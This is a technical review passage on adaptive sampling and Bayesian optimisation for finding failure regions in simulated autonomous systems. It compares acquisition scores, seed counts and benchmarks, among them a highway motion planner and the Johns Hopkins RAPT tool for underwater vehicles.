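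The same narrow focus makes adaptive search efficient. Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* considers a line with a single change from negative to positive. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change takes about 20 labels to reach an accuracy that would require labeling a million randomly chosen points. Each halving discards half the remaining line without checking it, which is safe only if there is no second change to find.

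The survey also describes learners that avoid this problem by keeping every cut-off that is still plausible and querying any item on which those cut-offs disagree. With seeds only at the two ends, every cut-off in between remains plausible, so these learners can still query the second group. A GP's σ is supposed to keep region B open to sampling in the same way for the drone, but it does so only if the length scale is short enough to leave that region uncertain.

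To address this, Dasgupta and Hsu group the unlabelled items first, sample at random within each group, and move on from a group once its labels turn out to be nearly all the same. Text and images often form natural groups. The drone's scenarios fill their square evenly, so the testers would have to divide it into boxes themselves, and a box containing region B would look entirely safe until a sample landed in that region.

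### The highway planner

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a search misses a type of failure in a driving system. The system is a motion planner, built by their team at the Politecnico di Milano, that follows or overtakes a slower car on a straight two-lane highway. A solver repeatedly plans the car's movements within limits. One hard limit keeps the car clear of the vehicle ahead, so the simulations contain no collisions, but the planner can fail in two other ways. The car may swerve off the road, or the solver may find no valid plan at the start, leaving no drive to simulate.

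The first tests varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the initial gap between them. A brute-force grid with 11 values of each parameter took 1,331 simulations. A clustering program sorted the results into three clusters, but only two contain failures: 56 off-road runs and 52 solver failures. The third contains the 1,223 successful runs. The failure clusters fill 4.2% and 3.9% of the grid, slightly less than the drone's regions.

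Each search began with 15 Latin hypercube seeds and could run 150 simulations in total. If the seeds had been drawn at random from the grid, they would have hit neither failure cluster 28% of the time, exactly one 51% of the time, and both 21%. The surrogate was a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a separate length scale fitted for each parameter.

Awasthi and colleagues compared two scores. Probability of improvement is the chance that a scenario turns out worse for the system than the worst result so far. With f_best as the lowest margin found, it is

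PI(x) = Φ((f_best − ξ − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where ξ is the smallest improvement that counts. Thompson sampling has no fixed ranking. At each step, the program draws one random function from all those the GP considers plausible and simulates the scenario where that function is lowest. A scenario's chance of selection is therefore its chance of being the worst case.

Suppose the drone's lowest margin so far is −0.5 metres, in region A. A scenario next to it has a μ of −0.45 and a σ of 0.1, and candidate B has a μ of 1.5 and a σ of 1. With ξ at 0, the probability of improvement is 31% for the neighbour and 2.3% for B, so the program always chooses the neighbour over B. Raising ξ to 0.5 metres would reverse that ranking. Thompson sampling would choose B at roughly one step in 50, which gives it a better than 80% chance of choosing B at least once in 90 steps if the predictions stay the same. But if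 the search finds a margin of −2 metres in region A, B's chance drops to about 1 in 4,300 per step, so a severe first failure can make even Thompson sampling unlikely to try B.

Both scores favor the worst case, so a search that gets stuck samples around the most severe failure it has found rather than along the edge of its region. It still misses any region it hasn't visited, as it would under lock-in.

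The GP learned either from the car's largest sideways displacement or from the solver's status, which shows whether the solver found a plan. The team ran ten searches with each combination:

| Score | Result given to the GP | Searches that missed a failure cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Sideways displacement | 0 of 10 |
| Thompson sampling | Solver status | 0 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Sideways displacement | 5 of 10 |
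| Probability of improvement | Solver status | 2 of 10 |

The median search needed fewer than 100 simulations, including the seeds, to hit each cluster for the first time. Off-road failures generally turned up earlier than solver failures, and their timing varied less. With only ten runs per row, the difference between two misses and none means little. If the two scores were equally reliable, a split that uneven would occur nearly half the time, while one as uneven as five misses to none would occur about 3% of the time.

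Awasthi and colleagues also plotted one search from each row, all four with the same seeds. Probability of improvement with displacement found an off-road failure, kept sampling close to it and never reached a solver failure. The other three searches found both clusters, so the seeds alone did not decide the outcome. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to probability of improvement being greedy, meaning that it exploits a good result once it has one. With solver status, even probability of improvement had to explore, because every result was the same, leaving nothing to exploit, until the search happened on a solver failure.

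Another reason for the misses is how the simulator records failures. When the solver finds no plan, the car never moves, and the recorded displacement is its starting position of 1.75 metres. A car counts as off the road at 3.5 metres, so a solver failure is recorded in the GP's data as a pass with 1.75 metres to spare. A search guided by displacement can therefore find solver failures only by chance. Thompson sampling found them in all ten runs because it spread its simulations more widely.

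Random sampling is a tougher test of the study's searches than its own comparison with the full grid, which makes them look very efficient. Random draws from the grid would take 37 simulations on average to hit both failure clusters, and 150 draws would miss one of them only about 0.4% of the time. Probability of improvement with displacement missed a cluster in half of its runs. The comparison is rough, because the failures lie towards a corner of the parameter ranges and a grid overrepresents corners. Still, if the goal is only to hit each cluster once, these results give little reason to prefer the adaptive search to random sampling.

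A second set of tests added the car's position in its lane, the wind and the road's grip. Off-road failures now made up 31% of a grid of 19,800 scenarios, and solver failures 3.6%. The searches started with 30 seeds, and 30 random draws would miss the solver failures about a third of the time. Thompson sampling with displacement found off-road failures quickly but had trouble finding solver failures, and one run needed 472 simulations to reach them. Random draws from the grid would need about 28 on average and would practically never need 472. The search was evidently simulating areas where the car slid off the road instead.

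Alternating between displacement and solver status at each step found the smaller cluster faster and in a more consistent time. This worked because the testers already knew that both kinds of failure existed and had a measurement for each. The stopping rule relied on the same knowledge, since each search could end once it had hit every failure cluster in the baseline. A tester with a new system has no such list, and if a search has found only off-road failures, nothing in the results shows that it should continue.

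### Missed clusters in text classification

*Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) describes the same problem in programs that learn to pick out documents on a topic by asking for labels near the current boundary. A topic may consist of several separate clusters of documents, and a program that starts with examples from one cluster can overlook the others, which is called the missed cluster effect. After 100 rounds of labelling on a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters the program had missed.

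The follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), shows that starting with some relevant documents is not enough to find the rest. Each run started with five relevant and five irrelevant documents and added 200 more labels. In one category, 84% of the documents that the final classifier marked as relevant were relevant, but it found only 23% of all the relevant documents. In another, it found 54%, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labelled data. In both cases, a user who checked only the documents marked as relevant would see few errors.

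To remedy this, they picked ten words typical of the documents labelled so far and restricted later choices to unlabelled documents containing at least one of them. Sensitivity rose by an average of 5.1% relative to its previous value, with most of the gain in medium-sized categories. The method relies on missed clusters sharing some vocabulary with known ones. It would help the drone's testers less, because region A has strong wind and a mast on the right, while region B has light wind and a mast on the left.

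Starting samples can miss large regions too. Osugi, Kun and Scott (2005), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation*, use a square divided into four equal blocks, with negative items in two opposite corners and positive items in the other two. If the starting samples come from only three blocks, a program that always requests the label of the item nearest its boundary may keep misclassifying the fourth block indefinitely. Ten random starting samples leave at least one block empty 22% of the time.

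Their program randomly explores or exploits at each step. To explore, it requests a label for the item farthest from all the labelled ones. If the new label changes the classifier a lot, the chance of exploring at the next step rises. Otherwise it falls, but never below 1%. On checkerboards with 8 to 27 blocks, this method overtook the others after 50 to 250 labels. On real datasets that needed little exploration, it did about as well as a program that only exploited.

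This rule suits a checkerboard because there are many blocks to discover, so exploration often finds a new one early. The drone has one undiscovered region, B, which covers 5% of the square. Until the search reached B, most exploratory simulations would confirm that a scenario is safe, and each such result would make further exploration less likely.

### How the type and number of seeds matter

In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) varied the type of seed set while keeping its size fixed at 20 sentences. Their program learned to recognise two classes of names in text, one common and one rare. They made ten seed sets of each of four types: random sentences, sentences with only the common class, sentences rich in the rare class, and sentences with no names.

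The effect was clearest in a collection where the two classes never appeared in the same sentence. In one run whose seeds contained no names, the program learned the common class but ignored the rare one for over 4,000 labelled words. When it chose whole sentences instead of single words, the delay was almost 30,000 words. Throughout the delay, it confidently classified the rare names as non-names. It found them by accident, after mistaking a few for uncertain examples of the common class, and then learned the class quickly. Using seeds rich in the rare class avoided most of the delay and hardly slowed learning of the common class.

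In a biomedical collection, choosing whole sentences largely removed the problem, because a sentence chosen for a name from the common class often also contained one from the rare class. Highway simulations offer a similar benefit if the surrogate uses both the displacement and the solver's status, which every run produces.

The best-controlled evidence on how many seeds to use comes from optimisation. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) drew a random function on a three-parameter grid of 1,331 points, gave the surrogate the correct kernel and length scale, and counted the simulations needed to find the best point. With expected improvement, the search needed an average of about 94 simulations in total with one seed, 76.4 with 16 and 81 with 35. With too few seeds, it spent its early steps at the corners, where σ was highest.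 Too many seeds added fewer extra simulations than too few, so the paper recommends erring on the high side.

On a four-parameter function, Latin hypercube seeds and a similar evenly spread design took 1.4 to 2 fewer simulations than random seeds, but the best number of seeds was still about three. Thompson sampling took about the same total number of simulations however many seeds it started with, but that total was higher than with the other scores.

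These numbers are too low for a search that has to find several regions. Cheon and colleagues were looking for a single best point, with a surrogate that could not have the wrong length scale. Sixteen random seeds would miss region B 44% of the time. Common rules of thumb have a similar weakness. Awasthi and colleagues cite two to five seeds per parameter, and Cheon and colleagues mention ten, which gives between 4 and 20 seeds for the drone. But for a given number of seeds, the chance of missing a region depends on the region's share of the space, not on the number of parameters.

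Tests on standard functions do not yield a general rule either. *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (2020) varied the share of the evaluation budget used for seeds on 24 functions. On most of the functions with many peaks, the share made little difference, which suggests that the adaptive steps were initially not much better than random ones. Larger shares sometimes gave better results. In one case, a search used 30% of its 128 evaluations for seeds, and none of the 89 later adaptive evaluations found a better point than the best seed.

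A search can still find a failure region that its starting samples missed, as one of Yeh's structural problems shows. The problem has four separate ways to fail and 100 parameters, only two of which matter. In each of 20 runs, every method started from the same 101 samples, but only 7 of the 20 starting sets included samples near all four failure boundaries. Four of the five methods that chose one scenario at a time still estimated the probability of every failure type to within a factor of two in all 20 runs. The fifth, a gradient-based search, did so in only six. It had sampled near all four boundaries in 19 runs, so it usually failed because it sampled too little in a region it had already reached.

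More seeds leave fewer simulations for tracing boundaries. Tracing the edge of one of the drone's regions to within 0.01 takes about 40 well-placed samples. If the testers use 20 of their 100 simulations as seeds, the other 80 are just enough to trace both edges, but the seeds have only a 40% chance of hitting both regions. With 72 seeds, that chance is 95%, but the remaining 28 simulations are too few to trace even one edge as finely. The testers could instead start with 20 seeds and choose some of the later scenarios at random, as in Bull's remedy, because a random scenario is as likely to land in region B at step 60 as at step 1.

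## Benchmarks with several known failure regions

When a test function is written as a formula, researchers can locate every failure region beforehand and check which ones a search finds. They can't do this with a real system, because nobody knows how many failure regions it has. The formula also takes almost no time to compute, so researchers can repeat the search from dozens of seed sets.

Cole and colleagues tested their search on a real system, a NASA spacesuit struck by a projectile, and on test functions. One spacesuit simulation took 18 hours on ten processor cores. After 200 simulations, they could say only that the samples were well spread and that many results lay near the threshold, which they call "circumstantial evidence" that the search was working. On the test functions, they compared the surrogate's labels with the correct ones in 5 or 10 million scenarios. Simulating 10 million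 spacesuit scenarios would take about 20,000 years on the same ten cores.

### Three functions with very small failure regions

Cole and colleagues ran each search 30 times on three standard functions and set the thresholds so that failures were rare. The last column of the table gives the chance that a set of random seeds would include at least one failure.

| Function | Parameters | Seeds | Final number of simulations | Failing share of the space | Failure regions | Chance of a failure among the seeds |
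|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | 2 | 10 | 30 | 0.97% | 2 | 9% |
| Ishigami | 3 | 30 | 200 | 0.01% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 60 | 500 | 0.11% | 2 | 6% |

Most searches therefore started with no failures and had to discover every region, so this comparison tests discovery much better than the cross-in-tray experiment, where 50 seeds almost always reached all four regions.

The failure regions within each benchmark differ in size. Branin-Hoo's formula gives two regions in a square. The one in a corner holds about 86% of the failing area and the one against an edge holds about 14%, so a search that misses the smaller region can still reach a sensitivity of about 86%. Ishigami has six thin, lens-shaped regions against two opposite faces of a cube, each less than 1% of the cube's width deep. The two largest each hold a quarter of the failing volume, and the other four each hold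 an eighth.

These positions make the regions easier to find with scores that reward σ, because those scores tend to place samples at the limits of the scenario space. The region around Hartmann-6's highest peak lies further inside, so this tendency does not help there.

### The rival scores

Cole and colleagues compared their entropy search with six other scores. Three of them rate each candidate by the surrogate's prediction at that point alone. The expected feasibility function (EFF), which Bichon and colleagues use in a method called EGRA, is

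EFF(x) = E[max(2σ(x) − |f(x) − h|, 0)]

E is an average over the surrogate's predicted distribution of the margin. A margin contributes more the closer it is to the threshold, and contributes nothing if it is more than two standard deviations away. On a predicted boundary, EFF equals 1.22σ, so it falls as samples accumulate there and reduce σ.

EFF is also positive everywhere, so unlike straddle, it can eventually lead a search to the scenario in region B that the surrogate confidently mislabels. That scenario has a μ of 2, a σ of 0.5 and an EFF of 0.004. Candidate A has an EFF of 0.012, but the mislabelled scenario ranks higher once σ along the known edge falls below about 3.5 millimetres.

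Ranjan's criterion has the same form but uses squared distances. Targeted mean squared error (tMSE) multiplies σ² by a weight that is largest where the predicted margin is near the threshold.

The other three scores estimate how much doubt would remain across the whole space after simulating a candidate:

- **SUR** (stepwise uncertainty reduction) aims to leave as little of the space as possible with a wrong label.
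- **tIMSE** averages the targeted mean squared error over the space.
- **CLoVER** looks for the largest reduction in entropy, averaged over the space.

Averaging over the space should counter lock-in, because a well-sampled boundary has high entropy only in a very thin strip. Suppose σ is 0.01 metres along the edge of region A and every scenario in region B has a 6.7% predicted chance of failing, like candidate B. The expected mislabelled area is then 0.06% of the square around A and 0.34% of the square inside B. One simulation at A can correct only part of that 0.06%. But averaging does not help when the surrogate assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. If it gives the scenarios in B a failure chance of 1 in 30,000, the expected error there almost vanishes and the search selects A again.

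CLoVER cannot calculate the uncertainty at every point in the space, so it adds up the uncertainty at a finite set of integration points. Cole and colleagues used 1,000. On Ishigami, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 random points lies in any of the six failure regions. If a region contains no integration points, resolving its uncertainty adds to the score only if predictions at neighbouring integration points also change. It would take about 80,000 random points to get, on average, one in each of the smallest regions.

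The experimental results are consistent with this. CLoVER did very well on Branin-Hoo with 1,000 points but struggled on the two functions with more parameters. Using 10,000 points significantly improved its results on Ishigami, while using only 100 made its results on Branin-Hoo worse.

### How the scores compared

| Function | Sensitivity | Error in the estimated size of the failing area |
|---|---|---|
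| Branin-Hoo | The entropy search and CLoVER led early, but all methods finished close together | The entropy search matched the three averaging scores and beat the other three |
| Ishigami | Ranjan's criterion finished with a higher average than the entropy search | The entropy search had a far smaller error than Ranjan's criterion |
| Hartmann-6 | The entropy search was high and more consistent between runs | The entropy search had an error nearly ten times smaller than the others |

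Sensitivity alone can't establish that a surrogate is accurate, because a surrogate that labels the whole space as failing has a sensitivity of 100%. On Ishigami, Ranjan's criterion had high sensitivity but a large size error, which suggests that it left many safe scenarios labeled "fail". The size estimate can also mislead, since a surrogate on Branin-Hoo that misses the smaller failure region but overestimates the area of the larger one by 16% gives exactly the right total area.

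The compared methods also differed in software. Cole and colleagues ran the entropy search and CLoVER in Python and the other five scores in R, with different programs fitting the GP. The two Python methods led early on Branin-Hoo, so differences in how the programs estimated the length scale may have contributed to that lead.

Choosing the samples for one Hartmann-6 search took 4.4 minutes with entropy, about an hour with each of the three pointwise alternatives, nearly two hours with SUR or tIMSE, and seven hours with CLoVER. This is a strong reason to avoid averaging when the simulator is fast. But CLoVER's seven hours cover 440 choices, or about a minute each, which is negligible next to an 18-hour spacesuit simulation. Testers with slow simulators can use many more integration points than the experiment did without adding much to the total time.

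### Why a coarse search can find more regions

An entropy search that always finds the highest point stays on a known boundary, so the good results need explaining. Cole and colleagues deliberately search the entropy surface in a coarse way:

1. The program spreads a small number of candidates over the space, ten per parameter, and draws a new set at every step.
2. It calculates the entropy of each one and keeps the best.
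3. From there, a standard optimiser climbs to the top of the nearest peak, and the program simulates that scenario.

As samples accumulate on a known edge, the strip of high entropy around it becomes so narrow that a few random candidates will usually miss it. An unexplored area has a lower but much wider peak. In the drone's square, when σ on the edge of A is 0.01 metres, only 0.24% of scenarios have higher entropy than candidate B. If the program draws 20 random candidates, there is a 95% chance that they all miss this strip and a 64% chance that at least one lands in region B. If every scenario in B has the same entropy as candidate B, and every scenario outside B and the strip has less, the search picks a scenario in B at about 61% of steps.

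This works only while region B has some entropy. Booth and Renganathan, who use the same search, point out that entropy can be low even where σ is high if the predicted margin is far from the threshold.

Cole and colleagues tested the idea on Ishigami by replacing their search with a simple choice of the best among 1,000 candidates, using either a fixed set or a new set at each step. The coarse search clearly beat both. This supports coarseness less than it appears to, because the alternatives also left out the climb. A set of 1,000 random candidates has a 90% chance of containing no failing scenario, so a search limited to a fixed set usually cannot simulate a failure, while the climb can move into a lens that lies between the candidates. Separating the two effects would have required a version that chose among many candidates and then climbed.

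### Evenly spread samples miss regions too

Cole and colleagues compared static and adaptive sampling on an easier version of the Ishigami function, in which about 0.1% of the space fails. They trained one surrogate on a Latin hypercube of 200 simulations, and another on a Latin hypercube of 30 simulations plus 170 that the entropy search chose. Over 50 repetitions, the adaptive design identified most of the failing scenarios, while the static design often missed some of the six failure regions and had much lower sensitivity.

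If 0.1% of the space fails, 200 random scenarios have only an 18% chance of including any failure. An adaptive search can follow falling margins towards a failure region that no seed has hit, but a static design cannot.

Adaptive sampling is therefore not in general the cause of missed regions. Random sampling has almost no chance on Ishigami, but it would have done better than the greedier searches on the highway planner, whose failure clusters were much larger. Sampling along a known boundary can waste simulations that random sampling would have used to find a large region, but the tester needs some way of using the margins to find tiny ones.

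Cole and colleagues also used the surrogates to estimate failure probabilities on harder versions of Ishigami and Hartmann-6. The surrogates from static designs rarely predicted any failures, so many estimates were zero. The estimates improved when the program counted a scenario as a possible failure if the surrogate's 95% confidence limit crossed the threshold. This often produced enough possible failures to guide further simulations, although the results still varied considerably. The change made little difference after an adaptive search, because σ near the boundary was already small.

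### Where each score falls between exploring and exploiting

Cole and colleagues' results show which searches did better, but not how much each one explored. Moran and Morato measure this directly, in a study they revised in April 2026. At each step they find the Pareto front for closeness to the predicted boundary and σ. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 along the front, call them a and s, and look for the candidate that minimises

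√(w(1 − a)² + (1 − w)(1 − s)²)

The formula selects the most uncertain candidate when w is 0 and the one closest to the predicted boundary when w is 1. For each sample that a score chose, the average of the w values that would have led to the same choice shows how strongly the score was exploiting at that step.

Their main test with several failure branches is a two-parameter function from structural engineering. The system fails if the parameters go too far in any of four directions, and a constant k sets how far out two of the four branches lie. The branches join at distant corners, but with k = 6 only about one scenario in nine million lies that far out. They are therefore effectively separate regions for a search that draws its candidates from likely scenarios.

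Each search began with ten Latin hypercube seeds and stopped at 200 simulations. Moran and Morato ran the search from 15 seed sets and recorded when its estimate of the failure probability came within 0.1% of the true value (for k = 6) or 0.2% (for k = 7) and stayed there for several steps.

| Score | Value of w during a run (k = 6) | Median simulations, k = 6 | Median simulations, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
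| U | About 1 throughout | Over 200 | Over 200 |
| EFF | About 0.5, rising to 0.8–0.9 after 25 steps | 187 | 189 |
| REIF | About 0.8, never fully 1 | 125 | 167 |
| ERF | Rises quickly, with occasional drops to 0.7 | 158 | 138 |
| Portfolio | Rises smoothly | 137 | 127 |
| Fixed schedule | 0 to 1 over 50 steps | Over 200 | 157 |
| Adaptive rule | Below 0.25, then close to 1 | Over 200 | Over 200 |

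REIF weighs σ against distance from the threshold in a fixed proportion. ERF accounts for both the likelihood and size of a potential labelling error, and Portfolio picks at random among several scores.

U did worst on both versions, failing to reach the target in nearly all its runs. Moran and Morato suggest that it gets trapped in some of the failure regions. The results show that U was slow, but not how often it missed a branch, because the targets are so strict. Missing a whole branch would make the estimate at least 20% too low for k = 6 and 10% too low for k = 7, which is 50 to 200 times the permitted error. A search can find all four branches and still fail the test because its boundaries are slightly off. In one U search that the paper maps, the error fell below 1%, so that search must have found every branch unless its errors happened to cancel.

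They do show that the surrogate's uncertainty is a poor indicator of error. For k = 6, the GP's uncertainty about U's estimated failure probability was low even though the error was comparatively large.

U ranked best on average among the eleven methods on an eight-parameter oscillator. Constant exploitation is efficient when a search mainly has to refine a boundary, so a test set without several failure branches would have made U look like a good general choice.

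Moran and Morato also included EIER, a score that estimates how much a simulation would reduce error across the whole space. To save time, the program calculates EIER only for the 500 candidates with the lowest U. Such a shortlist can remove the benefit of averaging. In the earlier example with a million candidates, nearly 2,400 on the edge of region A have a lower U than candidate B, so B would not make the shortlist. EIER finished third overall, but for k = 6 more than half of its runs missed the target.

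### What the adjustable rules gained

While the fixed schedule takes no account of the results, the adaptive rule looks at how much the estimated failure probability has changed, on average, over the last two steps. If that relative change is Δ, the weight on exploration is

1 / (1 + exp(−40(Δ − 0.2)))

A 30% change in the estimate gives exploration a weight of 0.98, and a 10% change gives it 0.02. Moran and Morato reason that a stable estimate may mean the search has found the important regions. But if the drone search is stuck on region A, its estimate also settles, at 5% of the square. Changes then fall below 1%, and the weight on exploration drops to about 0.0005. The fixed schedule avoids this particular problem because it explores early on regardless of what the surrogate predicts.

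Portfolio had the best average ranking across six functions, while the fixed schedule came second and the adaptive rule fourth. The adaptive rule ranked first on a seventh function, which has 40 parameters. Across all seven, the fixed schedule missed its target in 20 of 105 runs, the fewest of any method. On the four-branch functions, the fixed schedule and the adaptive rule both beat U but ranked below ERF and Portfolio. The two rules' main advantage is that they perform reasonably well on many kinds of function, although they are not the best at finding separate regions.

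One of the six was a version of Himmelblau's function. Unlike the version in Zanette and colleagues' experiments, it has a single failure region at the chosen threshold, shaped like a ring with a gap. It tests how well a search follows a long boundary, but not whether the search can find another boundary.

### Averages can hide a missed region

In Moran and Morato's four-branch results, the median error across the 15 runs falls below the target within 100 simulations for both the fixed schedule and the adaptive rule. But for k = 6, more than half of the runs never stayed below the target long enough to count within 200 simulations. Runs can be accurate at different times, so the median can be low at every step while most runs keep moving in and out of the target range. The paper's statement that its adaptive methods consistently meet strict error targets is therefore not true of every run.

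Average sensitivity can also hide missed regions. Suppose 27 of 30 Ishigami searches find everything, and the other three each miss one of the two largest regions. The average sensitivity is 97.5%, the same as if every search had found all six regions but drawn them slightly too small. The difference matters to testers, who, as Cole and colleagues note, can often run only one search. Cole and colleagues plot the spread of final results as well as the average, which can reveal unusually poor searches, but they don't count the regions each search found.

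*An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment* (Gouda, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses subset simulation, moving in stages from ordinary scenarios towards lower and lower margins. At each stage, the program sorts the predicted failures into clusters and draws new candidates around every cluster, so that they don't all come from one region. It chooses the number of clusters from the data. The paper reports only averages. On a function with two disconnected failure regions, the program needed an average of 27.5 simulations, compared with 44 for an earlier method. On a version of the four-branch function, it needed 39.7 instead of 69.

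The reported errors of 5.1% and 2.3% compare the true failure probability with the average estimate over 25 and 10 runs, respectively, so estimates that are too high and too low can cancel out. The smaller region of the first function accounts for about 28% of the failure probability, based on the function's formula. If one run in 25 missed it completely, the average estimate would fall by only about 1%. Gouda and colleagues say that their method finds the four branches consistently, but they do not report in how many runs it found all four.

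The clusters also contain only failures that the surrogate already predicts. Vořechovský (2022) warns in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* that subset simulation can get caught in a local minimum because it keeps moving towards lower margins. Repeating it may not help if every run starts from the same place. In the drone example, if margins fall steadily towards region A, all the candidates could move there before any cluster forms in B.

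If all 30 searches found every region, the true share of searches that miss a region could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit rises to 18% with 15 searches and 26% with ten. Betti and colleagues run their method on analytical functions with 200 different seed sets and report the share of runs that reach a given accuracy. This design would work well for testing whether a method finds separate failure regions, but each of their functions has only one connected boundary. They acknowledge that there is no obvious reason why their method would discover a second.

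## Underwater vehicle tests at Johns Hopkins

Test ranges have no formula that lists the boundaries they need to find. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help them find these boundaries for unmanned underwater vehicles. RAPT simulates many versions of a mission, looks for boundaries between different outcomes, and suggests pairs of scenarios for field tests. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes how it works. Mullins writes that earlier failure searches stop at the first failure or use later simulations only to refine it, a problem close to lock-in. He wanted RAPT to keep exploring thinly sampled areas for as long as there is computing time.

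### Four outcomes and six types of boundary

RAPT doesn't need a single performance margin. The tester lists what the vehicle should achieve, and the program sorts the simulated missions by which of these things happened. In Mullins's simplest example, a vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point, and the testers vary the position of one obstacle. There are four possible outcomes, or performance modes:

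| Performance mode | Reaches the goal? | Reaches the recovery point? |
|---|---|---|
| Total success | Yes | Yes |
| Mission success | Yes | No |
| Safety success | No | Yes |
| Total failure | No | No |

In more complicated missions, "mission" covers all the tasks and "safety" covers all the safety rules, such as avoiding obstacles.

Four modes make six pairs, so there can be six types of boundary. If only total success counts as a pass, three of these are failure boundaries, and the other three separate different kinds of failure. Each type can occur in many separate places. Mullins and colleagues point out that even a system with two modes could have an unlimited number of boundaries if its behaviour alternates between them.

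A search can therefore find every type of boundary and still miss some boundaries. Both of the drone's failure regions would count as mission success without safety success, because the drone gets past the mast but flies too close to it. A search that found only region A would have found the only type of boundary in this example and still missed the other region.

### Steepness multiplied by uncertainty

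RAPT can use either of two scores. One relies on a Gaussian process:

GP score(x) = |∇μ(x)|^g · σ(x)^v

Here |∇μ| is the steepness of the predicted result, and the tester chooses the exponents g and v. The other score uses only the samples closest to the candidate:

nearest-neighbour score(x) = V(x)^g · D(x)^v

V is the variance of the results at those samples, and D is their average distance from x. If the results are modes instead of numbers, V is the share of pairs of neighbours with different modes. For example, if four of the five nearest drone flights passed and one failed, 4 of the 10 pairs differ, so V is 0.4.

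Unlike entropy and straddle, these scores don't use a threshold. With a continuous margin, they could favour places where the margin changes steeply, even far above the threshold, and neglect a boundary where it changes gradually. The main vehicle study avoids this by recording only success or failure, so the outcome changes abruptly at every boundary.

The exponents set how strongly a known boundary competes with empty space. Suppose the margin at candidate A, on the known edge, changes at a rate of 10 metres per full parameter range, and σ there is 0.01 metres. At candidate B, the surrogate predicts a slope of only 0.5, but σ is 1 metre. With g set to 1, the GP score gives:

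| v | Score of A | Score of B | B ranks first once σ at A is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.22 m |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 m |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹³ m |
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | Never |

With v at 1 or 2, the search goes to B immediately. With v at 0.5, it first takes more samples around A. As v approaches 0, the number of samples it takes there before moving to B grows without limit. At 0, the score depends only on steepness, which further sampling does not remove, so the search has the same problem as one guided by entropy. With g at 0, it always samples where σ is highest, which Mullins and colleagues note would eventually spread the samples evenly. Only the ratio of v to g affects the ranking.

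A high v doesn't help where the surrogate predicts no change, because both scores multiply their two parts, and a steepness or variance of 0 makes the whole score 0. If the drone's results are just "pass" and "fail", and the five samples nearest to a scenario in region B all passed, the nearest-neighbour score there is 0 however far away those samples are. The score therefore has no floor in the sense of Zanette and colleagues' lemma, and every candidate near the edge of A whose neighbours disagree ranks above the scenario in B.

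RAPT can still leave a known boundary because it simulates scenarios in batches. At each step, it draws random candidates and simulates a batch of those with the highest scores. As in Cole and colleagues' coarse search, fewer and fewer candidates land in the narrowing strip around A, where neighbours disagree, so a large batch may have to include candidates from elsewhere. Suppose the program draws 1,000 candidates for a batch of 50, and only 20 lie in the strip. The other 30 must come from candidates that all score 0. If the program picks these 30 at random, there is a 79% chance that at least one lands in region B. With a batch of 20 or fewer, it would simulate only candidates in the strip.

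### Tests on functions with known boundaries

Mullins compared the two searches on three artificial functions. Custom2D has two inputs and a continuous output with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2D and Plates3D divide a square and a cube into patches with five labels, and the boundaries are the edges between patches.

The comparison also included a Sobol design, which spreads its samples evenly regardless of the results, and LOLA-Voronoi, an adaptive method. LOLA-Voronoi combines estimates of the local slope with the amount of empty space around each sample, but it is designed to make the surrogate accurate everywhere rather than to map the boundaries in detail.

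In two dimensions, both RAPT searches reached near-full coverage. Their precision then began to fall, and Mullins interprets this as a sign that they had saturated the boundaries and started exploring the rest of the space. The GP search put its samples closer to the boundary than the nearest-neighbour search did, but it had lower precision and coverage.

The table shows how many samples each method needed to cover 90% of the known boundaries.

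| Method | Plates2D | Plates3D |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 960 | Not given |
| GP score | 600 | 21,300 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 500 | 12,100 |

These figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact counts. The dissertation also gives the nearest-neighbour search only 59% coverage after 1,000 samples on Plates2D, which is inconsistent with 90% after 500. Its results for Custom2D and Plates2D are also nearly identical, although the functions are very different.

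The search covered 90% of all the boundaries, so it did not stay at the first one it found. But these functions make the rest fairly easy to find. Neighbouring patches share edges and corners, so a search that follows one boundary will often reach another. The drone's two regions are not connected in this way. The searches also started with plenty of information. On Custom2D, the program had 50 samples when it fitted its first model, and 50 random samples would miss a region the size of B only 8% of the time.

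The nearest-neighbour score is also much faster to compute. For 3,000 samples on Plates3D, it took about 2 seconds, compared with 33 for the GP score and 246 for LOLA-Voronoi. This difference hardly matters when one simulation takes hours, but it does with a million results. An ordinary GP would then need a similarity matrix with a trillion entries, or about 8 terabytes of data.

### Irrelevant inputs spread the search out

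Mullins then added to Plates3D up to ten inputs that had no effect on the result. After 10,000 samples, the nearest-neighbour search soon performed no better than the Sobol design. The search no longer concentrated on any boundary, which is the opposite of lock-in.

This happens because samples get farther apart as the number of inputs grows. If 10,000 samples are spread on an even grid, neighbouring samples are about 5% of each input's range apart with three inputs, and about 50% apart with 13. A candidate's nearest neighbours may then lie in entirely different patches, so their results differ almost everywhere. This makes V similar across the whole space, so the ranking depends mostly on distance.

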